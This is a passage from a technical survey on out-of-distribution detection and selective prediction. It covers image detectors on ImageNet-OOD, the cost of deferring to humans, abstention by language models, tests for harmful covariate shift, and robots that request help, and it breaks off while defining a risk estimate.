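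Guérin and colleagues consider a definition of this kind, which calls a set of images OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a level the user chooses. They accept that the definition is unambiguous but set it aside because it applies to sets, not single images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of systems that help aircraft land by camera, is closer to the repaired rule. It defines a model's scope as the inputs on which the model is "acceptably accurate", which is a looser condition than being right every time.

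Another study of camera-guided landing, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), instead checks whether the network's internal representation of an image contains the meaningful features that its final stage relies on. If they are missing, the system should discard the prediction, even if the output looks normal and confident. This would reject lucky guesses that the original rule accepts. But a network can pick up the right features and still make a mistake, so developers would need to measure how often its answers are right when those features are present.

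### What the estimate needs

A system that compares a score directly with t needs calibrated scores, so that answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. But a classifier that is right 80% of the time could score every answer 0.8 and be perfectly calibrated, and its scores wouldn't help anyone choose which answers to reject. Scores can also rank answers perfectly but be poor estimates of probability, as when every right answer gets 0.52 and every wrong one gets 0.51. Jaeger and colleagues therefore treat ranking and calibration as separate requirements. If the ranking is good, developers can skip calibration and use labelled examples to find a cut-off that keeps the error rate low enough.

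Those examples have to resemble the inputs that the system will meet. Averly and Chao set the MSP threshold for ResNet50 on ordinary photographs. Their results imply that about 17% of the answers MSP accepts at that threshold are wrong on photographs, compared with about 57% on sketches. MSP rejects most of the network's mistakes on sketches, but the network makes so many that the ones it accepts still outnumber the accepted right answers.

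Formal guarantees have the same weakness. Jaeger and colleagues used validation images to choose a threshold that would, with high probability, keep the error rate among accepted answers below a set limit, which was 15% for a CIFAR-100 classifier. The guarantee held on ordinary test images but began to fail as they corrupted the images more heavily. They call guarantees under unknown shifts an open problem.

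A model can also learn to predict its own errors from labelled examples. *ViLU* (2025) tested this for CLIP on 13 image datasets. A simple softmax-based score did well, beating some more complex methods, but methods that learned from data, including the paper's own, did better. Such a predictor also needs testing on any new style before its estimates can be trusted there.

When nobody has tested the system on a style, it has no measured accuracy to support its estimate. The repaired rule can then lead to the same decision as the reject-all-shift rule, as with the untested scanner, but only until someone has checked enough answers.

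## Whether detectors can tell a new style from a new class

A system with one score and one threshold can follow a rule only if the inputs it should accept tend to score higher than those it should reject. Full-spectrum detection and the model-specific rule both require correctly classified sketches (C+) to score above photographs of new classes (N). Most tests of new classes can't show whether they do, because the new classes also differ in style, and Yang and colleagues found that a detector can reject them for their style alone.

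### New classes in a familiar style

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) separates a new class from a new style by using new classes whose pictures look like the training photographs. The standard ImageNet classifier learns a thousand classes from a much larger collection, ImageNet-21K. The new classes come from the same collection, so the same process produced both sets of pictures.

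The harder task was making sure the new classes didn't overlap with the familiar ones. ImageNet's labels come from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. The team removed the thousand familiar classes and everything above or below them in the tree. "Frozen dessert", for example, sits above the familiar class "ice cream" and includes pictures of it. The team also set out to remove all living things, because their placement in the tree is inconsistent (cattle aren't under "herbivore", for example), but some remain on the final list, including nurses, astronauts and onions.

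Next they removed classes that a classifier could reasonably treat as variants of familiar ones. A classifier of dogs and vehicles might just as well be called a classifier of animals and vehicles, which would make a cat a familiar class in an unfamiliar form.

Other classes were far apart in the tree but looked the same. Nearly every picture labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver wearing one, and "scuba diver" is a familiar class. Checking all 5,074 remaining candidates against every familiar class would have taken over five million comparisons, so the team compared only classes with the same parent in the tree, such as "coffee maker" and "microwave", which left 13,831 pairs. This shortcut can miss lookalikes in distant branches, so they also inspected the thousand new images closest to ImageNet's own test photographs. The finished set has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

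Newer detectors lost most of their advantage over maximum softmax probability (MSP) on ImageNet-OOD. On OpenImage-O, a set of new classes from a different source, the average AUROC over 13 networks was 90.1% for ASH and 84.6% for MSP. On ImageNet-OOD, the averages were 79.5% for ASH and 79.8% for MSP, and the best of the nine detectors reached only 80.7%. ViM also lost its lead. It tended to give low scores to pictures that resembled textures, which appear to be more common in OpenImage-O.

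### The price of rejecting three-quarters of the new classes

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky then set the threshold of each of seven detectors to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD. The table shows the share of correctly classified familiar images that each detector rejected at its threshold. ReAct, one of the seven, caps unusually high values in the network's next-to-last layer.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs (F+) | Corrupted photographs, ImageNet-C (C+) | Renditions, ImageNet-R (C+) |
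|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy score | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| KNN | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |

A detector would reject 75% of C+ at this threshold if its scores for C+ and N had the same distribution. KNN and the Mahalanobis score reject more than that on both shifted sets, and ViM does so on corrupted photographs. In these cases, the detectors reject familiar objects that the network classified correctly more often than objects from classes absent from its training data.

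MSP and the energy score reject nearly the same share of ordinary photographs, but the energy score rejects 19 percentage points more of the renditions. A developer who looked only at the first column would have missed this difference. Even MSP rejects many renditions. If a system received 1,000 correctly classified renditions and 100 pictures of new classes (an invented mix), MSP would send a person 75 of the new pictures and 419 of the renditions.

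The losses are high because a single score combines different reasons for an image to look unusual. A painted ostrich and a photograph of an unfamiliar machine may both produce weak outputs, or features far from those of the training images. The threshold applies only to the combined score, so lowering it would accept some of the rejected ostriches but also more of the machines.

Even a slight change can have this effect. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in on the ostrich in a photograph that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. The network still gave the right answer, and the probability it assigned to that answer fell only from about 100% to 98%. Before the zoom, the photograph outscored 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD on MSP and on three newer detectors. Afterwards it outscored 95.3% of them on MSP, 83.7% on the energy score, 61.6% on ViM and 61.4% on ReAct. With a threshold that rejects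 75% of images from new classes, ViM and ReAct would reject the zoomed photograph.

To test whether renditions were easier to detect only because they were further from the training photographs, the team compared groups of renditions and new classes at similar distances from ImageNet. They measured distance with a separate network that had not learned from ImageNet. The energy score, ViM and ReAct still detected renditions more easily than new classes. For MSP, the difference was not statistically significant.

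The team also ran the detectors on networks with random weights. Because these networks are untrained, the detectors should have no basis for separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and AUROC should be about 50%. It was about 50% for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors tended to mark blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. The scores therefore partly reflect the image's texture and the network's structure, even before any training.

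This may help explain a seemingly contrary result. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection (2024)* graded new classes by how much they differed from the training data in class and in style. Detectors did best when the difference in class was large and the difference in style was small. If unusual styles always lowered scores, a larger difference in style would have made new classes easier to catch. But some changes, like noise in the random networks, raise scores. GradNorm and another detector, RankFeat, hardly responded to the size of the difference in class.

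### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores can't fully solve the problem. A classifier is trained to tell its own classes apart, not to distinguish them from everything else, so its features may omit the differences a detector needs.

In one experiment, a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) classified 95% of test images correctly. It was then shown dogs. The differences between cats and dogs don't help to tell a cat from a truck, and the network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, little better than guessing.

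The network's outputs have a related weakness, because they indicate only its confidence in choosing among familiar classes. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it did real trucks. Familiar images can also produce low confidence, since an ordinary ImageNet photograph may show several objects, each with its own class. Detectors that use the outputs separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

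To estimate how much of the problem lies in the features, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet photographs from those of ImageNet-OOD. They gave it labelled examples of both, which a real detector would not have. Even with features from the largest network, a version of DINOv2 trained on images from across the internet, the classifier's AUROC was below 95%.

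They go too far in calling this shortfall irreducible, meaning that no detector using those features could remove it. A linear classifier can only divide the features with a flat boundary, and a curved boundary might separate some of the remaining images. Detectors can also use earlier layers, which may keep information that the last ones discard. The experiment with dogs supports a narrower claim, that a classifier can be accurate on its own classes and still give a standard detector almost no useful information.

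A second obstacle is that developers don't know which features to use. When the team used the new images to choose the most useful directions in the feature space, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and the plants and animals of iNaturalist, so a developer would need to know in advance which new classes to expect.

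Adding an extra class for "anything else" has the same problem. The team trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but couldn't reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

All five rules reject N, so this argument counts against each of them. But the team also found a drawback specific to C+. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the new-class sets, though not on handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes with a covariate shift, including corrupted CIFAR-10 images and photographs of the same classes from other collections.

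This loss doesn't affect which images the detector should accept under full-spectrum detection, but under the model-specific rule it moves images from C+ to C-, so the system can give fewer correct answers. The loss may be avoidable, since Zhu and Zhang's TrustLoRA, which also uses outlier exposure, raised accuracy on corrupted images.

### When the class list decides what counts as style

ImageNet-OOD leaves out doubtful cases like the cat shown to a classifier of dogs and vehicles. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to settle such cases by arguing that the line between class and style depends on which classes the training data distinguish. An unseen breed of dog is a reasonable new class for ImageNet, which has many breeds as separate classes, but not for CIFAR-10, which has only "dog", because nothing in CIFAR-10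 training teaches the network to tell breeds apart.

In the simplest version of their theory, the images of each class scatter evenly around a centre μ. The "semantic difference space" S contains every direction in which those centres differ:

S = span(μ₁ − μ₂, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ)

The directions at right angles to S form the "covariate space". Long and colleagues prove that a linear classifier, once fully trained, ignores this space. If a new group of images differs from a familiar class only in those directions, a detector that uses only the classifier's outputs can't tell the two apart. With k classes, S has at most k − 1 dimensions, so a linear classifier of dogs, cats and horses can respond to differences in at most two directions.

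Suppose two numbers describe each picture, the first for body shape and the second for coat. These values are invented.

| Group | Body shape | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0 | 1 |
| Beagle | 4 | 1 |
| Poodle | 4 | 3 |
| Unseen breed | 4 | 5 |

Suppose first that the classifier learns only "dog" and "car", and that all its training dogs are beagles. The two centres differ by (4, 0), so S contains body shape but not coat. The classifier ignores the unseen breed's unusual coat and correctly labels the breed "dog", so for this classifier the breed is a change of style.

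Now suppose it learns "beagle", "poodle" and "car" as separate classes. Beagles and poodles differ by (0, 2), so S also includes coat. The unseen breed is neither a beagle nor a poodle, so it is now a new class, even though its pictures haven't changed.

A detector may still fail to reject the unseen breed even though the classifier's output now responds to the coat. If the classes are equally common and each has a variance of 1 in both directions, the log-odds of "poodle" over "beagle" are 2(c − 2), where c is the coat value. A typical poodle has c = 3, which gives log-odds of 2 and a probability of 88%. The unseen breed has c = 5, so its log-odds are 6 and its probability of being a poodle is 99.8%. MSP would rank it as more familiar than a typical poodle. Long and colleagues describe a difference within S as necessary for detection, and this example shows that it isn't sufficient.

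The theory also seems to predict that changes of style should not affect the scores, but ImageNet-OOD shows that they often lower them. The more general version of the theorem helps explain why. It limits how strongly a network's output can respond to a change in style, but the limit is looser where training data are scarcer. A network trained on images of dogs on grass, sand and snow learns to ignore the ground, but if the training set contains no drawings, the theorem places no limit on how the network responds to pencil lines.

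*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition (2024)* treats class and style as two independent axes, so a system would check for a shift along each one separately. That can work once someone has fixed the class list, and in Long and colleagues' linear theory the class and style spaces are at right angles. But a developer who splits "dog" into breeds changes which differences count as class and which count as style, and would need to decide again which ones the system should tolerate.

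### Real light and real cameras

Many of the shifted images in these tests are drawings or digitally corrupted photographs. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) produced shifts with a camera instead. They displayed 2,000 pictures from Tiny ImageNet on a large screen in a dark room, then photographed each one repeatedly with the ceiling lamps on or off and with different sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting set, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. It doesn't capture how light falls on solid objects, since every photograph shows a screen.

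The shifted photographs' scores ranged from those typical of familiar pictures to those typical of new classes. EfficientNet-B0, the network used for the detection tests, correctly classified 58.1% of the photographs taken at manual settings. For every 1,000 of these photographs, accepting all would give 419 wrong answers, and rejecting all would withhold 581 right ones.

Baek and colleagues tested five detectors on these photographs under the model-specific rule. The average MSP score tended to be higher at camera settings where the network was more accurate, as it should be. ViM's scores rose sharply at settings where accuracy was close to zero, so it accepted many wrong answers. Yet ViM did better than the other four detectors on five sets of new classes, so a developer who chose a detector by those results would have picked the wrong one for bad lighting.

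A system with a camera can also take the picture again, an option none of the five rules includes. EfficientNet-B0 classified 51.4% of the photographs correctly with automatic exposure and 83.8% with the best manual settings, close to its 88.1% on the original pictures. The team picked those settings after seeing the accuracy they produced, so retaking pictures in practice would probably help less.

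Some photographs had lost the visual evidence needed to recognise the object, as happened with the lesion hidden under ink. But people could not always tell which ones. Some photographs from the best settings were so pale that people struggled to see what they showed, while some from the worst settings looked clear. This complicates any plan to reject images that people find unreadable.

Training on digital corruptions didn't help a network in these conditions either. When Baek and colleagues added AugMix and a similar technique to a ResNet-50's training, its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 51.7% to 57.4%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell from 50.4% to 49.1%. Success on artificial blur and noise is therefore weak evidence that a system will work in a badly lit room.

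### Which rules the scores can follow

*ImageNet-OOD* grades the same scores under several rules, so its results show which rules current detectors come closest to following. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the 13 networks. The familiar images are ordinary ImageNet photographs in the first two columns of numbers and renditions in the last two.

| Detector | Semantic-shift-only | UOSR | Full-spectrum, renditions only | Model-specific, renditions only |
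|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 86.9% | 48.0% | 76.1% |
| Energy score | 79.9% | 83.1% | 38.9% | 66.4% |
| ASH | 79.5% | 81.0% | 46.2% | 71.7% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 82.5% | 35.9% | 67.1% |
| KNN | 59.3% | 55.0% | 36.9% | 52.7% |

None of these scores separates renditions from new classes as the full-spectrum rule requires. Every AUROC in that column is below 50%, so a random image from a new class scores higher than a random rendition more often than not. The usual full-spectrum test is easier because it also counts ordinary photographs as familiar. SEM, which subtracts an estimate of style, separated the two for typed letters but not for textures and scenes.

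A score that identified the kind of shift would let the system respond to each kind differently. Jaziri and colleagues want to distinguish even individual types of corruption, partly because some need a specific remedy, such as removing noise.

The reject-all-shift rule is easier to follow for some shifts than for others, as MDSEns's results on new scanners and surgical smoke show. The network's outputs are a poor basis for this rule because developers try to build networks whose answers stay the same when the style changes, as Li, Lu and colleagues point out. As developers get closer to that goal, the outputs carry less information about style.

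MSP had the highest AUROC of all nine detectors under both rules based on correctness, UOSR and the model-specific rule. This fits Averly and Chao's finding that it was generally the best at separating C+ from C-. It is weaker at separating C+ from N, so a developer using MSP can accept more of the correctly classified renditions only by also accepting more than a quarter of the new classes.

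## What each rule costs when rejected inputs go to a person

The best rule for a system depends partly on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. Asking a person to check a sketch that the classifier labelled correctly wastes their time. The harm from accepting a wrong answer can range from a mislabelled holiday photograph to a missed tumour.

In an invented example, a system receives 1,000 pictures. Of these, 800 show familiar classes in a familiar style, and the model gets 760 right (F+) and 40 wrong (F-). Another 150 show familiar classes in a changed style, and the model gets 90 right (C+) and 60 wrong (C-). The other 50 show new classes (N). Asking a person about a picture costs 1, and the person is always right. Accepting a wrong answer costs c, so c is 5 if one mistake is as bad as asking five times.

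### Rules applied perfectly

| Rule | Pictures sent to the person | Wrong answers accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-spectrum | 50 | 100 | 50 + 100c |
| Reject-all-shift | 200 | 40 | 200 + 40c |
| Model-specific | 150 | 0 | 150 |

The reject-all-shift rule sends the person 150 more pictures than full-spectrum detection does, and this prevents 60 errors. Sending the extra pictures is worthwhile if 60c is more than 150, which means c is above 2.5. Full-spectrum detection is better if c is below 2.5, and the two rules are equally good at exactly 2.5.

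The model-specific rule always costs less than the reject-all-shift rule. It also costs less than full-spectrum detection if c is above 1, meaning that a mistake costs more than asking a person. If c is below 1, asking costs more than the mistake it could prevent, so the system should never ask.

The same comparison works for a single picture. If an answer has probability p of being right, accepting it costs (1 − p)c on average, while asking costs 1. The system should ask if

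(1 − p)c > 1, or p < 1 − 1/c

With c = 5, the classifier should ask a person about any answer that is less than 80% likely to be right. This is a case of Chow's rule. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) states the rule as rejecting an input when the best available action has a higher expected cost than rejection.

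They also separate two errors that the example treats as equal: mistaking a stranger for someone the system knows, and mistaking one known person for another. If the first costs c₁ and the second c₂, the system should ask when P(new class) × c₁ + P(known class, wrong answer) × c₂ is greater than 1. A door lock that recognises faces would need a high c₁ but perhaps a low c₂, since both people it confused would be allowed in.

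### A trigger that makes mistakes

A real system relies on a deference trigger, a test for when to ask a person instead of acting on its own answer. Suppose the trigger accepts every picture of a familiar class in a familiar style and rejects every picture of a new class. Among the shifted pictures, it rejects 80% of the model's mistakes (48 of 60) and 30% of its right answers (27 of 90). The person then receives 50 + 48 + 27 = 125 pictures, and the system accepts 40 + 12 = 52 wrong answers, for a total cost of 125 + 52c.

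The trigger costs less than full-spectrum detection if c is above about 1.56, and less than the reject-all-shift rule if c is below 6.25. Above 6.25, rejecting every shifted picture costs less, even though the model gets 60% of them right.

The upper limit comes from the shifted pictures that the trigger still accepts. The model gets 63 of these right and 12 wrong, an error rate of 16%. Accepting one costs 0.16c on average, which exceeds the cost of asking when c is above 1/0.16 = 6.25. The lower limit comes from the 75 shifted pictures that the trigger rejects. The model gets 48 of these wrong, or 64%, so asking about them is worthwhile only if c is above 1/0.64, or about 1.56.

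Neither limit depends on how many shifted pictures arrive, as long as the error rates stay the same. The same reasoning applies to pictures in a familiar style, where the error rate is 5%, so if c is above 20, the person should look at all 1,000 pictures.

A developer who expects costly mistakes can also make the trigger stricter. Suppose a higher threshold rejects 95% of C- but also 60% of C+. The person then receives 161 pictures, and the system accepts 43 wrong answers. The error rate among accepted shifted pictures falls to 3 in 39, which raises the upper limit to 13.

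| c | Full-spectrum, perfect | Reject-all-shift, perfect | First trigger | Stricter trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 240 | 177 | 204 |
| 2 | 250 | 280 | 229 | 247 |
| 5 | 550 | 400 | 385 | 376 |
| 10 | 1,050 | 600 | 645 | 591 |
| 20 | 2,050 | 1,000 | 1,165 | 1,021 |

The comparison favours the two older rules because it assumes they have perfect detectors. It also treats each error as separate, which suits pictures better than a robot's actions, where one mistake can lead to others.

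### When the person is wrong or busy

If the person is also wrong about a share e of the pictures, the average cost of asking rises from 1 to 1 + ec. Asking is worthwhile only if the model's error rate exceeds the person's by more than 1/c. With e at 10%, the first trigger's upper limit rises from 6.25 to 1/(0.16 − 0.10), or about 17. If the person is wrong 16% of the time or more, rejecting the remaining shifted pictures never lowers the total cost, however large c is.

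A single value of e may be too optimistic, because the pictures a system rejects may also be hard for people. The request itself can also affect the person's answer. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study missed more treatments when told that the AI had deferred.

The person may also have too little time. Suppose they can check only 100 of the 1,000 pictures, and the system must act on its own answers for the rest. If it picks 100 at random from the 200 that the reject-all-shift rule would send, the person corrects about 55 errors and 95 remain. If it picks them from the 125 that the first trigger would send, the person corrects about 78 and 72 remain. The trigger leaves fewer errors for the same 100 questions, so it is better whatever c is. The reject-all-shift rule's advantage at high values of c depended on having someone to check all 200 pictures.

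### Questions from sources the model has not seen

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang measured this trade-off for models that answer questions about a passage of text. They trained BERT, a language model of the time, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each test mixed 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of five other sources, such as news stories and trivia quizzes. Every question had an answer in its passage, so the other sources differed in style and difficulty, but the model could have answered all of their questions correctly.

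The model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly. Its accuracy on the other sources ranged from 18% on SearchQA to 48% on TriviaQA. Kamath and colleagues wanted to maximize coverage, the share of questions the system answers, while keeping 80% of its answers right.

Their baseline score was the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, equivalent to maximum softmax probability (MSP). This score was overconfident on the new sources. At a probability of 0.6, about 80% of the model's answers were correct on SQuAD but only about 45% on the new sources, so a single threshold let through too many wrong answers from the new sources.

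They then trained a second model, called a calibrator, to predict whether the first one was right. It used the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one unfamiliar source, and the test used a different unfamiliar source. The table gives averages over all 20 pairs of sources.

| How the system decides whether to answer | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
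|---|---|---|
| Probability that the question comes from SQuAD | 37.91% | 14.26% |
| Probability of the chosen answer | 48.23% | 21.07% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD examples only | 53.67% | 26.68% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and one other source | 56.06% | 29.42% |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are right | 74.92% | 66.59% |

The first row ranks questions by how familiar they look, as the reject-all-shift rule would. Its poor result is partly due to an imperfect detector. With a perfect detector, the model could answer only the SQuAD questions, which make up half the test, for 50% coverage at 81% accuracy. That would beat the baseline but not the calibrator. The model would still miss the 90% accuracy limit unless it also rejected some SQuAD questions, because the rule doesn't account for the model's mistakes on familiar material.

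The 80% limit also applies to both sources combined, and accuracy differed widely between them. Of the questions that the calibrator accepted, 68% came from SQuAD, and 89% of those answers were right. The rest came from the new source, and only 60% of those answers were right. A user who asked only about the new material would get four wrong answers in ten, even though the system met its limit overall. By Chow's rule, that user should prefer to have a person answer if a wrong answer is more than about 2.5 times as bad as having to ask a person.

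Some of these errors were not really errors, because the team counted an answer as right only if it matched a listed answer exactly. Of the 100 confident mistakes they examined on TriviaQA, 62 were valid alternatives or slightly different extracts from the passage.

### Language models that can decline to answer

More recent language models write their own answers and can also decline to answer. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested ways of deciding when Qwen3-14B, an openly available model, should decline short factual questions. A right answer earned 1 − τ points, a wrong one lost τ points, and declining earned nothing, so answering gains points on average if the chance of being right is above τ. They tested τ at 0.65 and 0.85, which correspond to c of about 2.9 and 6.7 in the example with pictures.

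For their baseline, they asked the same model whether its answer was true or false and converted the response into a probability. They compared this with a separate selector trained on 8,000 of the model's answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. On new TriviaQA questions, the selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among the answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Using reinforcement learning to train the answering model itself to decline gave no consistent improvement.

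The selector did much worse on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. Without refitting, it still beat the baseline but scored below a system that declined every question. The selector was trained only on TriviaQA, whereas Kamath and colleagues had also given their calibrator examples from a second source.

How well a model checks its own answers can vary as much between sets of questions. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models verify their own answers. On ARC-Challenge, with errors limited to 10%, one Qwen model could answer 0.9% of the questions using a score based on the average likelihood of the answer's words, and 46.3% using the self-check. On TruthfulQA, the self-check did worse than another likelihood score. When the model answered 80% of the questions, 39.5% of its answers were wrong with the self-check and 37.5% with the other score.

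Telling a model how bad a mistake would be has had little effect on whether it answers. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty for a wrong answer that ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. With a penalty of 100, answering gives a better expected score than declining only if the model is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question.

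The team then applied the threshold outside the models, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.537 to −0.087, with scores scaled by the penalty and averaged over penalties of 10 or more. All ten models improved, but all ten still scored below the zero they would have got by never answering. Their stated confidence was too high. A developer can set c outside the model, but the threshold still needs a trustworthy estimate of p.

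The two rates used for the trigger were invented, but *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) measured versions of both. It compared how often models declined questions they had earlier answered correctly and questions they had answered incorrectly. On the SimpleQA question set, GPT-4o declined 84.6% of the questions it had got wrong, but also 65.1% of those it had got right. Gemma 4 31B declined 16.9% and 14.1%, respectively.

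Putting these rates into the example, purely as an illustration, narrows the range of c in which the trigger beats both older rules. The range is about 2.2 to 4.4 with GPT-4o's rates and about 2.25 to 2.55 with Gemma's. A trigger that rejected right and wrong answers equally often would never beat both rules, because the limits of the range would meet at 2.5, where the older rules cost the same.

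Related research uses questions that nobody could answer as asked. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of someone who asks how much medicine to give a dog but leaves out its weight. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include such questions, and found that training models to reason at length lowered the models' rate of correctly declining to answer by 24% on average.

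Unanswerable questions resemble pictures of new classes more than restyled pictures of familiar ones, because no definite answer is right. Doing well on one kind of input doesn't imply doing well on the other. When Kamath and colleagues used their calibrator to find unanswerable questions, it scored 54.0%, little better than the 48.9% from always giving the more common response.

### Judging a whole source at once

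The NQ-Open result suggests another option, accepting or rejecting a whole source of inputs instead of judging each input. Suppose the 150 shifted pictures in the invented example come from two new cameras. The model gets 81 of 90 right from camera A but only 9 of 60 from camera B. A system that accepts everything from A and rejects the new classes and everything from B sends 110 pictures to the person and accepts 49 wrong answers. Its cost is 110 + 49c, which is less than the first trigger's 125 + 52c at every value of c. It needs no detector for restyled pictures, only a record of which camera took each one.

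This works because the model's error rates on the two cameras differ so much. If the model were wrong 40% of the time on both, knowing the camera wouldn't help, and the system would have to judge each picture individually. The two approaches also combine well, since a calibrator can take the source into account. Passage length probably helped Kamath and colleagues' calibrator partly by indicating the source, because passages from different sources differ greatly in length.

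As with a new scanner, checking a sample of answers would show the error rate for each camera. If no one is available to check them, a developer can test for a change in the inputs, but *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that such tests don't measure the model's performance and can raise an alarm when accuracy hasn't fallen.

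Many changes in a model's inputs do no harm, so Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, tried to detect only the harmful ones. They trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 80 degrees in steps of 20, and it was about equally accurate at every angle from −5 to 85 degrees. Ginsberg (2023), in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, reports that blacking out the corners of digit images barely affected a network, probably because the digits sit in the middle.

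Their method, the Detectron, takes a small batch of unlabelled inputs from the new source. It trains more classifiers of the same kind as the one in use, to agree with it on the training data but disagree with it as often as possible on the new batch. Disagreeing is hard if the training data determine how to classify the new inputs. When the classifiers can disagree easily, several that do equally well on the old data give different answers on the new, so there is little reason to trust any of them.

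To set the threshold for disagreement, the Detectron repeats the process 100 times on fresh batches from the original source. It raises an alarm if the new batch produces more disagreement than 95% of those runs, which limits false alarms to about 5%. A second version compares how evenly the classifiers' combined probabilities are spread, and generally did better. The table shows how often that version raised an alarm.

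| New source | Performance, old to new source | Alarm with 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected CIFAR-10 images | 87% to 77% accuracy | 35% | 56% | 92% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 93% to 81% accuracy | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Heart patients in other databases | 0.88 to 0.70 AUROC | 45% | 88% | 100% |

With ten tissue images, the best of the older methods raised an alarm only 42% of the time. Performance fell on all three new sources, so these figures measure how often the test catches a harmful change, not how often it raises a false alarm over a harmless one.

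The formal definition also differs from harm in the ordinary sense. Ginsberg and colleagues call a shift harmful if some set of classifiers that all do well on the old data disagree with each other more often on the new data. The classifier in use could still be right when the others disagree with it. All of them could also agree and be wrong, which Ginsberg and colleagues expect if the classifiers are too simple for the task. If the classifiers are very flexible, even small changes count as harmful. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) pursues the same goal by looking for a signal that changes only when the model gets worse.

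Whether to withdraw a classifier depends on its error rate, which an alarm doesn't give. On the tissue slides, the error rate rose from 7% at the original hospital to 19% at the new one. If doctors are always right, sending them every slide is worthwhile only if c is above 1/0.19, or about 5.3, at the new hospital and above about 14 at the original. With c at 3, the classifier should stay in use at both, despite the alarm. With labelled examples, a system can track the error rate directly. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) assumes that a labelled batch may arrive after each change in conditions, and aims to keep the error rate among accepted answers below a fixed limit.

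Ginsberg and colleagues warn that if the test leads a hospital to withdraw the model, patients there may receive worse care than patients elsewhere. When they trained a classifier on pictures of light-skinned celebrities, the test quickly raised an alarm about pictures of other people. They argue that developers should collect more varied data instead of relying on such alarms. If the new hospital has few specialists, asking one costs more. At four times the usual cost, sending them every tissue slide would be worthwhile only if c were above about 21.

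## Robots and game-playing agents that ask for help

The calculations with pictures treated each error as separate, but a robot acts many times in a row, and each action affects what it faces next. This changes what counts as a right answer.

A low maximum softmax probability (MSP) doesn't always indicate a mistake, because several actions may be acceptable. If a drone can pass a pillar on the left or right and its network gives each option a probability of 0.5, the MSP is low even though neither is a mistake. Disagreement with a person isn't a reliable sign of error either. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, point out that a robot's gripper can safely take a different path from a person's through empty space, but not while it is trying to grasp something.

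An error may also be irreversible. A surgical robot that has cut an artery can't undo the damage by working carefully for the rest of the operation.

Finally, an action that is right for a person may be wrong for the robot. Suppose a robot carrying a tray can take a narrow corridor or a longer, wider one. A skilled operator gets through the narrow one 99% of the time, but the robot succeeds only 60% of the time there and 90% of the time in the wide one. If the operator steers the robot into the narrow corridor and then hands back control, the robot is worse off than before it asked. So robots need a different label from the one used for classifiers, which is whether the model's answer matches the true one. A natural choice is the probability that the robot will finish the task if it takes this action and then carries on alone.

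### Asking when a state is new or risky

Hoque and colleagues built a trigger around an estimate of that probability. Their robots learn by imitating a person and hand over control when they need help. Let Q(s, a) be the discounted probability that the robot reaches its goal if it takes action a in state s and continues alone. Then

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

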